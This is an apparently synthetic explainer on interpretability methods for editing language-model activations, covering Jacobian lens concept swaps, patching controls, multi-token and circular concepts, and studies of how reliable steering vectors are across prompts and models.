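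The earlier experiment that replaced these results at different depths supports the same conclusion, and it didn't use lens vectors. To replace 21 with another value, the researchers averaged activations over many prompts in which the first result had the new value. They subtracted the average over prompts in which it was 21, then added the difference to the residual stream at a single layer. The edit changed the answer around layer 71 but had no effect at earlier or later layers. Replacing 42 worked around layer 79, and replacing 49 worked only in the last few layers.

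The difference vector for 21 had an effect only while the model still needed the first result. If it had contained the final answer, it should also have had an effect in the last layers, where editing the answer directly worked. Nanda thinks that finding the same depths with a different method rules out many ways the lens result could be spurious.

### Which part of the vector changes the answer

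The test with 90 two-hop prompts also shows which part of a concept's representation produces the effect. Anthropic's researchers split each averaged vector into a J-space component, built from 25 lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component typically held only 10 to 15 percent of the variance.

The researchers made a similar split for the test in which the model names an item it has chosen. In one trial, swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" changed the sport Sonnet 4.5 named. They repeated this over 14 categories, choosing replacements that had not been among the model's ten most likely answers. They took these vectors from the "Tell me about" prompts and scaled all the edits to the same size. The table shows the results of both experiments.

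| What the researchers swapped | Two-hop questions: new answer ranked first | Naming an item: new item in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% | 88% |
| J-space component | 61% | 59% |
| Remainder | 28% | 5% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates held at their clean values | 6% | 0% |

The last row tests whether the remainder works on its own. Editing the remainder could lead later layers to work out "ant" again and write it into the J-space, where the model could use it to get "6". To prevent this in the two-hop test, the researchers held the J-space coordinates for the concept's name and for the words in its J-space component at their values from the clean run. Success fell from about 25 of the 90 prompts to about five, so most of the remainder's effect depended on changes to the J-space.

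The remainder may still matter, because holding the coordinates stops "ant" from entering the J-space but also keeps "spider" there at full strength. The 6 percent therefore shows how rarely the remainder can override the original concept, not whether the model needs the remainder when both parts represent the same concept.

The split also can't rule out that the edit inserts the answer, because the 25 lens vectors used to rebuild "China" could include the one for "Beijing". Swapping the component would then swap some of the answer too. The experiment helps locate the effect of an edit, but the timing and arithmetic tests are better evidence about how the edit works.

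The naming test is even less able to rule this out, because "Rugby" is both the concept and the answer. Still, swapping the remainder almost never changed what the model named, even though the remainder holds about 93 percent of the variance in those vectors. The answer only had to reach the top five, which is easier than reaching first place.

### Pathways the model does not normally use

An earlier, broader objection applies even when a vector contains none of the answer. It concerns activation patching, in which a researcher copies an activation, or part of one, from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that copying only the part along a chosen direction can change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant.

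Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is −1 for goat prompts and 1 for cat prompts, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for both, but later layers would answer "meat" if it were 1. Copying the whole cat activation, (1, 0), over the goat activation, (−1, 0), doesn't change the answer because the second number stays at 0. Copying only the part along the diagonal direction (1, 1) produces (0, 1), and the model answers "meat". A researcher who tried only the diagonal would conclude that it represents the animal, even though the model doesn't use the second number for either prompt.

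Makelov and colleagues found approximately this structure in the eighth multi-layer perceptron of a language model. Their direction had two parts. The layer's output weights cancel the first part, so that part cannot affect anything later in the model. The second part produced the effect, but it differed much less between the two kinds of prompt than the first did. Copying more dimensions of the activation didn't solve the problem, since the effect was slightly stronger with 100 dimensions than with one.

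*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) reports that, in this case, copying only the part of the activation along the direction scored 46.7 percent on a measure of how far the output moved, while copying the whole layer's activation scored −8 percent, a small move the wrong way. The paper adds that Wu and colleagues (2024) dispute the interpretation that the edit used a dormant pathway. Either way, the large effect of copying one part is weak evidence of what the model was doing before the edit, because copying the whole activation had almost no effect.

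The mathematics explains how a part can have more effect than the whole. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations, and let w be the gradient of the output measure, meaning how fast it rises with each number in the activation. Copying only the part along a direction d of length 1 changes the output by approximately

effect of d = (w · d)(d · Δ)

Adding this up over a full set of perpendicular directions gives w · Δ, the approximate effect of copying the whole activation. One direction can therefore exceed the total only if the others combined move the output the opposite way. In the example, w is (0, 1) and Δ is (2, 0). Scaled to length 1, the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1) have effects of 1 and −1, so the total is 0.

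Methods that search for the direction with the largest effect tend to find edits that simply insert the answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested distributed alignment search, which learns which part of an activation to copy. When they trained it to make the desired answer as likely as possible, copying along a single learned direction just before the output of Qwen2.5 0.5B moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. When they changed only the training goal, to matching the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. At most locations inside the network, copying along a learned direction also had more effect than copying the whole activation, which at some of these locations had no significant effect.

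The Jacobian lens is less exposed to this problem because it averages over unrelated passages and doesn't train on the test questions. But it looks for directions that affect the output, and a direction can do that even if the model makes little use of it. Reading the source concept in an unedited run gives some protection, because it shows that the concept's vector is active before the edit. Taking the size of the swap from the activation also helps. Neither protection prevents a researcher from searching by hand for the largest effect, by trying different layers and strengths until "meat" ranks first.

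Large edits have a further problem. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz's summary, Grant and colleagues (2026) show that interventions can push activations outside their normal range and activate hidden pathways. The double-strength swap may well do this, since in the earlier worked example it left −2 units of goat, an amount that might never occur in an ordinary run. Nanda points out that stronger edits also magnify any error in the vector. The 25 extra successes that Anthropic's researchers got by doubling the strength are therefore weaker evidence than the first 76.

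### A checklist of controls

These controls should use the same layers and token positions as the swap being tested. It helps to record the score for "meat" minus the score for "grass" as well as the top-1 answer.

1. Swap the answers. Exchange "grass" and "meat" in several bands of layers, and do the same with "goat" and "cat". If the animal swap never works earlier than the answer swap, it may only be inserting "meat".

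2. Try random directions of equal size. The answer should stay "grass". This is an easy test to pass, because a random direction in 1,600 dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.025 with any given concept. An edit of the same size between two other animals, such as from sheep to cow, is harder. Anthropic's researchers used a control of this kind when they tested whether a model could avoid naming an implied concept. Removing that concept's vector in the early part of the middle layers made failures about five times as common, while an equally large edit against another concept in the same category had a much smaller effect.

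3. Add "cat" without removing "goat", then remove "goat" without adding "cat". If removal alone produces "meat", that may be the model's default answer for an animal it can't identify, and the cat vector has contributed nothing. If addition alone works as well as the swap, there is no evidence that removing the goat mattered.

4. Reverse the swap. A prompt that describes a cat should now get "grass". An edit that merely damages the animal's representation might produce "meat" by default, but it is unlikely to produce the right answer in both directions. This control can't rule out an inserted answer, since a vector that contains "grass" would also pass.

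5. Ask unrelated questions. Facts about tractors or France should not change. It is also worth checking the score for "meat" when the question is what the goat's young are called. If the cat vector promotes "meat" directly, the score should rise there too, even if "kittens" comes first.

6. Copy whole activations from a real cat prompt. The prompt needs the same number of tokens, with the words in matching positions, and the researcher copies the activations at every position of one layer. In a standard transformer, this gives exactly the answer of the cat prompt, so it shows how far a real change of animal moves the scores. Suppose "meat" minus "grass" is −4 for the goat prompt and 3 for the cat prompt, a difference of 7. A swap that raises it from −4 to 10 has moved it by 14, and the extra 7 points come from the edit rather than from anything the model does when it reads about a cat.

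## Concepts that one vector does not capture

A swap that passes all of these controls for one pair of concepts can have no effect for another. With the same model and formula, Anthropic's swaps at the ordinary strength succeeded in most trials with countries but in none with number words. The difference most likely comes from the concepts themselves or from the vectors that represent them.

### Loading

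In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the failures cluster where the source concept was only weakly present before the edit. The researchers measure this presence with a quantity they call loading, which for "goat" would be

loading = average of h · v_goat / (|h| |v_goat|)

A concept's loading is the cosine similarity between the activation h and the concept's lens vector in a clean run, averaged over the position that names the concept and the position where the model gives its answer. Loading predicted swap success well. Countries had the highest loading and swapped most reliably, while number words had the lowest and swapped poorly.

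Part of this link follows from the swap formula, because a swap can only move what it finds. If the two concept vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, an ordinary swap changes the activation by

√2 × (loading of source − loading of target)

as a share of the activation's own length. With invented loadings of 0.30 for "goat" and 0.02 for "cat", the edit is about 40 percent as long as the activation. If the loading of "goat" is only 0.05, the edit shrinks to about 4 percent, and doubling the strength only brings it to 8. This may be why doubling the strength in Anthropic's test gained only 25 more successes, when 116 trials had failed.

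A swap can therefore fail at low loading either because the model isn't using the concept or because the edit was too small. To find out which, a researcher can measure how strongly the cat vector is present when the model reads a real description of a cat. They then remove the goat vector and add the cat vector at that strength, instead of the strength taken from the goat prompt. If the answer becomes "meat", the vectors were fine and the first swap was too weak.

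The correlation also rests on less evidence than 192 trials would suggest, because the trials used only 16 items in four categories. Countries also differ from number words in many ways besides loading, including the questions one can ask about them. I would treat a low loading as a warning, not proof, that the edit will fail.

 

### Why number words fail

Anthropic's researchers offer two explanations for the zero. The model may compute with small integers outside the J-space, in which case the calculation doesn't use the lens vectors. Or it may represent small integers in a form that doesn't align with the lens vectors for words like "three" and "seven".

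Lens vectors worked for some numbers in the swaps of intermediate results and character counts, but not for the 4 and 17 given in the arithmetic prompt. This is consistent with the explanation that the model handles some small numbers outside the J-space, but also with a mismatch between those numbers and their vectors. Earlier work cited in *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found numbers arranged along a helix, which gives some reason to expect a mismatch.

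One way to distinguish between the explanations is to build vectors for "three" and "seven" by averaging activations over varied prompts, then test them on all four questions about the number. If one pair of vectors changes all four answers, the model has a shared representation of the number that the lens vectors do not capture. If each question needs its own vector, the model probably handles the number separately for each task. In both cases, averaged vectors are the next thing to try if the only goal is to make the edit work.

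### Measuring loading before the edit

For the goat prompt, the researcher runs the model once without an edit and calculates the cosine similarity with "goat" at each layer in the band. The prompt never names the animal, so there is no obvious position to measure, but the end of the description ("rocks") and the final token ("mostly") are reasonable choices.

The loading of "goat" on a prompt means little without a comparison, because activations tend to share components that have nothing to do with the prompt. Useful comparisons are the loadings of "cat", "sheep" and "tractor" on the same prompt, and the loading of "goat" on a prompt about tractors. If "goat" loads barely higher than "sheep", the model may be representing a farm animal in general, and a swap from "goat" will leave most of that representation in place. A practice set that includes both successful and failed animal swaps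 can then show how high the loading must be for a swap to work in a particular model.

Loading also depends on the question. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how long a line of text was, number tokens appeared among the top three lens readings at twenty positions in the prompt. When they asked for the first letter of the count, number tokens appeared at even more positions, although the model never had to output a number. A loading measured on "eats mostly" may not hold for "has young called", so each question needs its own measurement.

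### When a concept takes several tokens

The Jacobian lens has one vector per token, so it has none for "black hole". The vector for "black" is a poor substitute because "black" also begins other phrases, such as "black coffee". Adding or averaging the vectors for "black" and "hole" doesn't work either, since the result is the same for "hole black". A single written word can have the same problem if the tokenizer splits it, as it does with "blackmail".

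Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, give an example from Llama 3.1 8B. They describe an object whose gravity traps light and ask the model to name the boundary around it. The answer is "event horizon", so the model should work out "black hole" as an intermediate step. At layer 24, the Jacobian lens ranks "black" eighth. This ranking is a useful clue, but swapping "black" for "white" would not turn the object into anything in particular.

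The template lens, also from Anthropic, builds a vector for the whole phrase. In the version that Gong and colleagues made, a language model first writes 200 different openings that "black hole" would naturally complete, none of which contain the phrase. The model under study then reads each opening, and the researchers record its activation at the last token. The vector is

t = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_phrase − μ)

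where μ_phrase is the mean activation for this phrase, μ is the mean over all phrases, and Σ is the covariance. The small term λI keeps the inverse stable. Apart from that term, this is the covariance-corrected mean that Stein's lemma connects to the Jacobian lens, with "the model will say this phrase" in place of "the model will say this token".

Gong and colleagues propose Concept Lens, a method that needs fewer resources and gets the vector from how the model itself processes the phrase. They put the phrase in a prompt that instructs the model to remember a concept, followed by the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." They take activations from that sentence, subtract the usual activation at each position, and average the results with fixed weights. Because the sentence is unrelated to concepts such as black holes, any differences between phrases should come from the model's representation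 of the concept it was told to remember. Anthropic had seen a similar effect when its researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. "Orange" ranked first in the lens readings in the middle of the word "crookedly".

The resulting vector v_c belongs to one layer, c. To edit another layer, s, Gong and colleagues look for the vector v that minimises

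|J_s v − J_c v_c|² + λ|v|²

Here J_s and J_c are the average Jacobians of the two layers. The first term penalizes differences in the average effect on the model's output, and the second keeps v from growing very long to reproduce effects that layer s can hardly produce.

Phrases have no lens vector to check the result against, so the researchers tested the method on 500 words that do. They split each word into two tokens, such as "air" and "port", and used the method to build a vector from the pieces. The closest of the 500 lens vectors was the original word's in 98.0 to 99.8 percent of cases, depending on the model. Using the first piece alone, or the average of both, never exceeded 66.8 percent. This is good evidence that the method recovers a word's meaning from its parts, though a split word is an easier case than a phrase for which the model has no single token.

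### Swapping one phrase for another

Gong and colleagues then tested the vectors in 2,400 trials on each of five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They wrote 1,200 pairs of prompts, where each pair asks for the same kind of fact about two concepts without naming them, and edited each prompt towards its partner. The edit removes the source concept from the last 12 positions and adds the target concept to the last few. The amount added comes from a clean run on the partner prompt, so it doesn't shrink when the source concept has a low loading.

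The table gives the percentage of trials in which the partner's answer entered the ten most likely tokens or continuations. The figure in brackets is the percentage in which this happened and the original answer also dropped out of the top ten.

| Model | Concept Lens | Concept Lens, adding only | Template lens | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.5 (38.2) | 39.6 (22.2) | 27.9 (7.2) | 3.6 (1.6) |
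| Gemma 3 12B | 48.0 (44.2) | 40.9 (31.8) | 12.2 (4.3) | 3.1 (1.4) |
| Qwen3 14B | 48.6 (41.9) | 42.8 (24.8) | 14.8 (2.1) | 4.0 (1.5) |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27.6 (15.7) | 20.1 (6.8) | 6.7 (1.4) | 4.8 (1.1) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.2 (59.0) | 58.0 (54.9) | 16.8 (9.8) | 1.7 (0.8) |

These figures use the Jacobian lens. The results were similar with R-lens, a variant designed to give better readings in early layers. The best model reached 60.9 percent with R-lens, or 59.4 percent with the original answer displaced.

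Concept Lens clearly moves answers in the intended direction, but the results vary a lot between models, and not in order of size. In the largest model, adding the target without removing the source did nearly as well as the full edit, so there is little evidence that the removal mattered. Each trial also uses only one question, so the vector for "black hole" might simply insert the phrase "event horizon".

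These top-ten rates can't be compared with Anthropic's top-1 rates of 40 and 70 percent. Neither can the stricter figure in brackets, because a result with the new answer first and the old one second would pass Anthropic's test but fail the stricter one.

The two papers also report very different results for the template lens. In Anthropic's swaps of single-token concepts, covariance-corrected means did about as well as Jacobian lens vectors. In Gong and colleagues' trials, the template lens displaced the original answer in only 1.4 to 9.8 percent of cases, which in two of the models is hardly better than a random direction. The concepts, models and edits all differ, so both results could be right. Gong and colleagues also built the template lens themselves as a baseline for their own method, and their protocol specifies the edit only for their own vectors. A researcher who needs a vector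 for one phrase could reasonably try both methods, since building two vectors takes little work. Most of the work in the template lens is preparing a bank of thousands of phrases, which is needed only for reading unknown concepts.

### Concepts arranged in a circle

Some concepts have single tokens and are strongly present, but don't behave like independent directions. The average activations for the seven days of the week lie roughly on a circle in calendar order. If the circle has radius 1 and the days are evenly spaced, the point halfway on the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre. It is between 0.8 and 1.2 from every day, so it isn't close to any of them. On a similar circle of months, the point halfway between opposite months, such as January and July, is the centre.

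In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), from the company Goodfire and several universities, tested what a model does at such points. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the activations at layer 28 for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Then they replaced the model's activation with 50 points in turn, either along the curve or along the straight line between two days' averages.

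Steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday moved the most likely answer through Tuesday and Wednesday. Steering along the straight line made probability jump between days that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of that line, tokens unrelated to the task sometimes became more likely than any single answer, and Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* notes that the predicted tokens are sometimes not days.

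To put a number on this, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's ordinary output probabilities. They measured how far each edited output p was from the nearest point q on that curve, using

distance = −log(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …)

which is zero when p and q are identical, and added up the distances along the path. For weekdays the total was 0.34 on the curved path and 0.93 on the straight one, and for months it was 0.36 and 1.09. Letters of the alphabet and people's ages, which lie on open curves, gave similar ratios. On average the curved path stayed 2.8 times closer to ordinary outputs. *Curveball Steering* (2026) found the same tendency in synthetic data, where straight-line steering fell further behind as the curvature increased.

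However, both paths start and end at the same points, so if the edit replaces Monday with Thursday completely, the route makes no difference and the 2.8 is no reason to expect more successful swaps. The curve matters when an edit stops partway or goes too far. Suppose the lens vectors for the days lay exactly on the circle. A swap from Monday to Tuesday would land on Tuesday at the ordinary strength, but at double strength it would land outside the circle, closer in direction to Wednesday than to Tuesday. Raising α after a failed swap, which is sensible for countries, could therefore give the wrong day.

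The circle also makes it hard to change one day without changing others. In the same idealised case, swapping Monday and Thursday reflects the whole circle, which also swaps Tuesday with Wednesday and Friday with Sunday, and leaves only Saturday in place. Real lens vectors have components outside the circle's plane, which should weaken this effect, but an experiment that swaps two days still needs a question about another day as a control.

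Gupta and colleagues found little support for the idea that the curve is the model's real scale of time, with a point between two days meaning something like "late on Monday". They edited the same model at layer 2, a much earlier layer than Wurgaft and colleagues used, and moved around the circle at constant speed. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as if the model had seven separate states. They also collected 49,678 passages of ordinary text ending in a weekday. The activations gathered around the seven days, and the arcs between them were empty.

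Time of day shifted the activation towards the neighbouring day by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it by similar amounts. Moving the activation along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for a train, while moving it in a direction off the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

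The straight line between two days passes through states the model doesn't use, and much of the curve seems to as well, at least in early layers. The smooth transitions at layer 28 may reflect how the model prepares its answer more than how it represents days. For swapping one day for another, the safest target is the average activation for the new day, rather than a point between the two.

### Relations such as "previous" and "next"

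"Next" is harder to represent with a vector than "Monday", because what it does depends on what it applies to. It turns Monday into Tuesday and Thursday into Friday, and on the circle these two steps point in different directions. Averaging the steps makes matters worse:

(Tuesday − Monday) + (Wednesday − Tuesday) + … + (Monday − Sunday) = 0

The mean difference between each day of the week and the one before it is exactly zero, whatever the shape of the loop, because each day is added once and subtracted once, so this method gives no vector to add. A rotation by a seventh of a circle would take each day to the next, and the reverse rotation would give the previous day, but a rotation is a matrix, not a vector. Anthropic's paper mentions earlier work by Hernandez and colleagues that similarly represents relations with linear maps, such as one for "plays instrument" that takes "Miles Davis"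 to "trumpet".

The Jacobian lens should also have trouble with relations, because it averages effects over many contexts. "Next" makes "Tuesday" more likely in one context and "Friday" in another, and these effects mostly cancel in the average. The remaining effect is a tendency to produce the word "next", which may have little to do with counting days.

Relations can still be edited, because a model also has to represent which relation the prompt asks for, and that representation can behave much like an ordinary concept. Swapping "doubled" for "tripled" worked this way. So did most of Deng and colleagues' edits to which fact about a country a question asked for, but few of their edits to verb changes worked. So to change "next" to "previous", it makes more sense to edit the model's representation of the request, at the words "day after", than to push the activation for Monday backwards.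 Even a successful rotation would need checking, because Gupta and colleagues cite evidence that a model can arrange a concept in a circle without using the circle for its calculations.

### Recognising each failure

These problems leave different traces in the output, provided that the researcher saves the probabilities of several answers and not just the top one.

| What happens after the edit | Likely problem | What to check |
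|---|---|---|
| "Grass" stays first and "meat" rises a little | Low loading | Compare "goat" with "sheep" in the clean run, then add a fixed amount of "cat" |
| Answers about a number don't move at all | The lens vector doesn't match the number | Try "7" instead of "seven", then an averaged vector |
| The answer fits something else that shares a word with the target | The vector covers only part of a phrase | Count the tokens and build a vector for the whole phrase |
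| A stronger edit gives a neighbouring day or month | The concepts lie on a curve | Plot the probability of every day as α rises from 0 to 2 |
| "Next" works after Monday but not after Thursday | The vector captures one example of a relation | Try the same vector on every day |

If none of these patterns fits, the researcher can copy the whole activation from a real cat prompt at only the layers and positions that the swap uses. If the answer changes to "meat", the information passes through those layers and positions, and the problem is the vector. If the answer stays "grass", a better vector is unlikely to help, and the edit probably needs to be made at another layer or position.

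## Tasks that ignore the edit and results that vary by prompt

Even with a well-chosen vector, layers and positions, an edit can leave part of the output unchanged, because some of the model's computations don't use the representation that the edit replaces. An edit can also work on one prompt but fail, or even push the answer the wrong way, on another with almost the same meaning.

### The answers change but the writing does not

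In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, swapping "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of a question made Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as if a Spanish passage were in French. Anthropic's researchers also tried the swap on two tasks that depend on the passage's language, though the model isn't asked to identify it. In one, the model had to continue the passage. In the other, it had to say whether the passage switched languages partway through, after the researchers had inserted a French sentence into the Spanish.

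Their experiment with line lengths had a similar design. When a model continues a text whose lines are similar in width, it breaks its own lines at about the right place, so it must keep some kind of character count. The researchers applied the earlier swap from the forties to the sixties at every position in the prompt.

| Task | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
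| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches languages | Yes | Yes |
| State the length of a line | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that length | F | S |
| Continue the text with line breaks | breaks at about the right place | breaks at the same place |

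The pattern held across eight passages in the language experiment and eleven in the line-length experiment. With the edit, the model still detects the French sentence, which shouldn't stand out if the whole model treated the passage as French.

Each experiment has a limitation, though. "Spanish" appeared in the lens readings about equally often in every task, so the swap had something to exchange, but the researchers edited only the question's tokens. The model could still get the language from the unedited passage when it continued the text. The line-length swap covered every position, but numbers were almost absent from the lens readings when the model was only continuing the text, so there was almost nothing to exchange. This shows that the model can place a line break without the lens vectors for numbers, but not that it would ignore those vectors if they were active.

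In another Anthropic experiment, researchers showed the model a JavaScript function and told it to imagine that the code was Python. They measured the lens reading for "Python" and the activation along a direction that separates real Python from JavaScript, with the direction's J-space component removed. They repeated this for verb tense, part of speech and capital letters, using 24 examples per property. The instruction typically raised the lens reading by several standard deviations but changed the activation along the other direction by no more than about one. Text that really had the property changed that activation by three to six standard deviations. A model can therefore hold two representations of one property, and changing the one in the J-space may not change the other.

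The same split could easily happen with the goat. The edited model might answer "meat", "kittens" and "meow", then continue a story about the same animal by having it lower its horns. Someone who only asked questions would miss this, so it helps to add a prompt that asks the model to continue a description, then count how many details fit a goat and how many fit a cat.

### Flexible and automatic tasks

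Anthropic's researchers explain these results by distinguishing flexible tasks from automatic ones. In a flexible task, the model has to use a piece of information, such as a language, in whatever way the prompt asks, for example to name an author who wrote in it. An automatic task is routine enough that the model can have a dedicated mechanism for it, as it might for continuing Spanish text in Spanish. The lens vectors seem to matter for flexible tasks, where many different computations need the same information in a common format.

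To find out which tasks need these vectors, the researchers removed the ten most active ones at every position across a band of layers, except those for words that the unedited model was about to output. Even the version that covered the most layers had almost no effect on multiple-choice exam questions, sentiment classification, picking the odd one out or finding an answer in a given text. But on two-hop questions, analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets and trivia, it reduced Sonnet 4.5's performance to well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

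Some of these results are hard to predict from the definitions. The exam and trivia questions both test knowledge, but the edit hurt performance only on the trivia, perhaps because the model had to produce an answer instead of choosing one. The paper gives one-step factual recall as an example of an automatic task, yet swapping countries usually changed the answers to one-step prompts like "the capital of France is".

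These two findings may be compatible. Removing a vector tests whether the model needs it for a task, while swapping it tests whether it can influence the model's answer. If the model has two routes from "France" to "Paris", it could still answer correctly after losing one of them, and still change its answer when a swap makes that route lead to "Beijing". Researchers therefore can't predict whether a swap will change the model's answer just from knowing that it can do the task without the vectors.

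The paper suggests that one could define automatic tasks as those that don't depend on the J-space. This definition would be precise but useless for prediction, because one would have to run the edit to find out whether a task is automatic. The researchers acknowledge that they have "no way of predicting in advance" whether an arbitrary computation will use the J-space.

The wording of the question can also affect whether an edit works. In one test, the researchers gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", and no word for "adjective" appeared in the lens readings. When they asked what part of speech the next word would be, such words appeared at three positions in the same passage. Asking "Which animal is this?" might likewise bring "goat" into the J-space, where a swap can change it. If so, a test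 made up only of direct questions would overstate how much of the model's behaviour an edit changes.

Letting the model reason in writing might weaken the effect of an edit. Removing the lens vectors hurt its performance on maths problems much less when it wrote out its working. In the goat test, if the model writes "this is a goat" before the edit takes effect, later steps can read the word from the text. Direct answers and answers with written reasoning therefore belong in separate groups.

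### Prompts on which the edit works backwards

A vector's effect can vary widely even among prompts of the same type. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect on each prompt, whereas earlier studies had mostly reported averages. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 datasets of two-choice questions about traits such as sycophancy and willingness to accept correction. For each dataset, they computed a mean difference vector at the token that gives the answer, then added it at the last token of new questions.

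They tried seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded

m = score of the answer that shows the trait − score of the other answer

Tan and colleagues plot m against the strength, fit a straight line, and call its slope steerability. If m is 1, 2 and 3 at strengths of −1, 0 and 1, the slope is 1 and the vector works as intended. Values of 3, 2 and 1 at the same strengths give a slope of −1, which means the vector has the opposite of the intended effect.

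An average can hide such reversals. If half the prompts had a slope of 2 and the other half had −1, the average would be 0.5, and the vector would look mildly effective. Tan and colleagues found slopes of both signs in every dataset, and in several datasets the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the questions.

A reversal rate near half can mean that the vector has no real effect, because small, random changes would move about half of the prompts the wrong way. It could also mean that the vector has a real effect that depends on the kind of prompt. The second explanation seems to fit some of these datasets, where the slopes formed two separate clusters, one of them below zero.

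The answer format explains part of the variation. In some datasets, the vector worked better when the answer that showed the trait was labelled A, and in others when it was labelled B. Whether that answer was "Yes" or "No" mattered in a similar way. The researchers had already balanced the labels in the data they used to compute the vectors, so balancing is not enough to remove the problem. Correcting for a model's general preference for "A" wouldn't help either, because that preference shifts m by the same amount at every strength and so doesn't change the slope. In many datasets, much of the variation remained unexplained.

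The vectors also worked less well, on average, when the instructions around the question changed. Tan and colleagues added text that encouraged or discouraged the trait, either in the user's message or in the system prompt, which holds the model's standing instructions. Datasets that were easy to steer before the change mostly remained so. The rank correlation (1 means the two rankings are identical) was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts on which the unedited model behaved similarly. This is a problem because people usually want to steer a model towards something it would not otherwise do.

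These reversal rates probably don't carry over to swaps between animals. Tan and colleagues added a fixed amount of a trait to two older models, while the size of a swap depends on the activation. When Anthropic's swaps failed, the top answer usually stayed the same. The problems with averages and answer formats still apply to both kinds of edit, however. Edits may affect answers given as a digit, such as the number of legs, differently from answers given as a word.

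### What the training examples can predict

Rewording the prompts used to build the vector doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compared vectors built from several prompt styles, using 250 training samples and 500 test samples for each combination of style and dataset. All styles raised the average score, but 29 to 43 percent of the test samples moved the wrong way. For the six hardest datasets to steer, about half of them did.

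Braun's (2025) master's thesis at the University of Tübingen, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, identifies two warning signs in the activations used to build the vector. It covers 36 of these datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat.

One is how well the training examples agree on a direction. Each example gives a difference d between the activation for the answer that shows the trait and the activation for the other answer. The steering vector v is the mean of these differences, and their agreement is

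agreement = average of (d · v) / (|d| |v|)

Suppose two examples give the differences (1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.2). Their mean is (1, 1), and their agreement is 0.98. The differences (3, 1) and (−1, 1) have the same mean, but their agreement is only 0.45, because (−1, 1) is at right angles to the mean. Both pairs produce the same vector, but the second pair gives much less reason to expect that vector to work on a new prompt. Across the datasets, higher agreement predicted more reliable steering.

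The other sign is how well the vector separates the two kinds of example. One projects all the activations onto the vector and calculates

d′ = (mean of positive projections − mean of negative projections) / standard deviation within the groups

If two groups have means of 3 and 1, they barely overlap when the standard deviation is 0.5 (d′ = 4) but overlap a lot when it is 4 (d′ = 0.5). Datasets with better separation between the groups were easier to steer.

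Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. This is plausible, but low agreement could have other causes. A dataset might mix several behaviours that the model represents separately, or contain bad examples, as Tan and colleagues suggest for traits they could not steer. One way to check is to split the examples into groups and build a vector for each. If every group has high agreement and its vector works within the group, the dataset was a mixture and straight directions are adequate.

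Braun also compared seven styles of training prompt. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and mostly on the same datasets. This suggests that how well steering works depends more on the behaviour than on the wording of the prompt, although Davarmanesh and colleagues found that the token position can matter a lot.

Both checks use activations that the researcher has already collected, so they take almost no extra work, but they don't replace the edit. For a goat vector averaged over varied prompts, low agreement would be a reason to look at the individual prompts before editing anything.

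### Models that do not respond

A steering method's success on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) took three methods that had worked on a handful of models and tested them on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

One of the methods, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual. It doesn't edit activations. Instead, it reads a prediction from an earlier layer with the logit lens and favours tokens whose probability has risen most since then:

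new score of a token = log(final probability / earlier probability)

DoLa excludes tokens with a very low final probability. The table gives percent accuracy on two tests of factuality, TruthfulQA and FACTOR, without and with DoLa.

| Model | TruthfulQA | FACTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 → 32 | 58 → 63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 76 → 76 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 51 → 48 |
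| Mistral v0.1 7B | 32 → 32 | 76 → 76 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 69 → 68 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 67 → 67 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 82 → 82 |

Only Llama 1, the one family for which DoLa's developers had reported results, improved clearly on both tests. Pythia gained three points on one test and lost three on the other. These are the best results from a search over settings, which favours DoLa, so the lack of improvement elsewhere is fairly convincing. Da Silva and colleagues also found that the original study had skipped a normalisation step, an omission that can favour answers of a certain length. When they corrected this, Llama 1's gain on another TruthfulQA measure fell from 23 points to 11.

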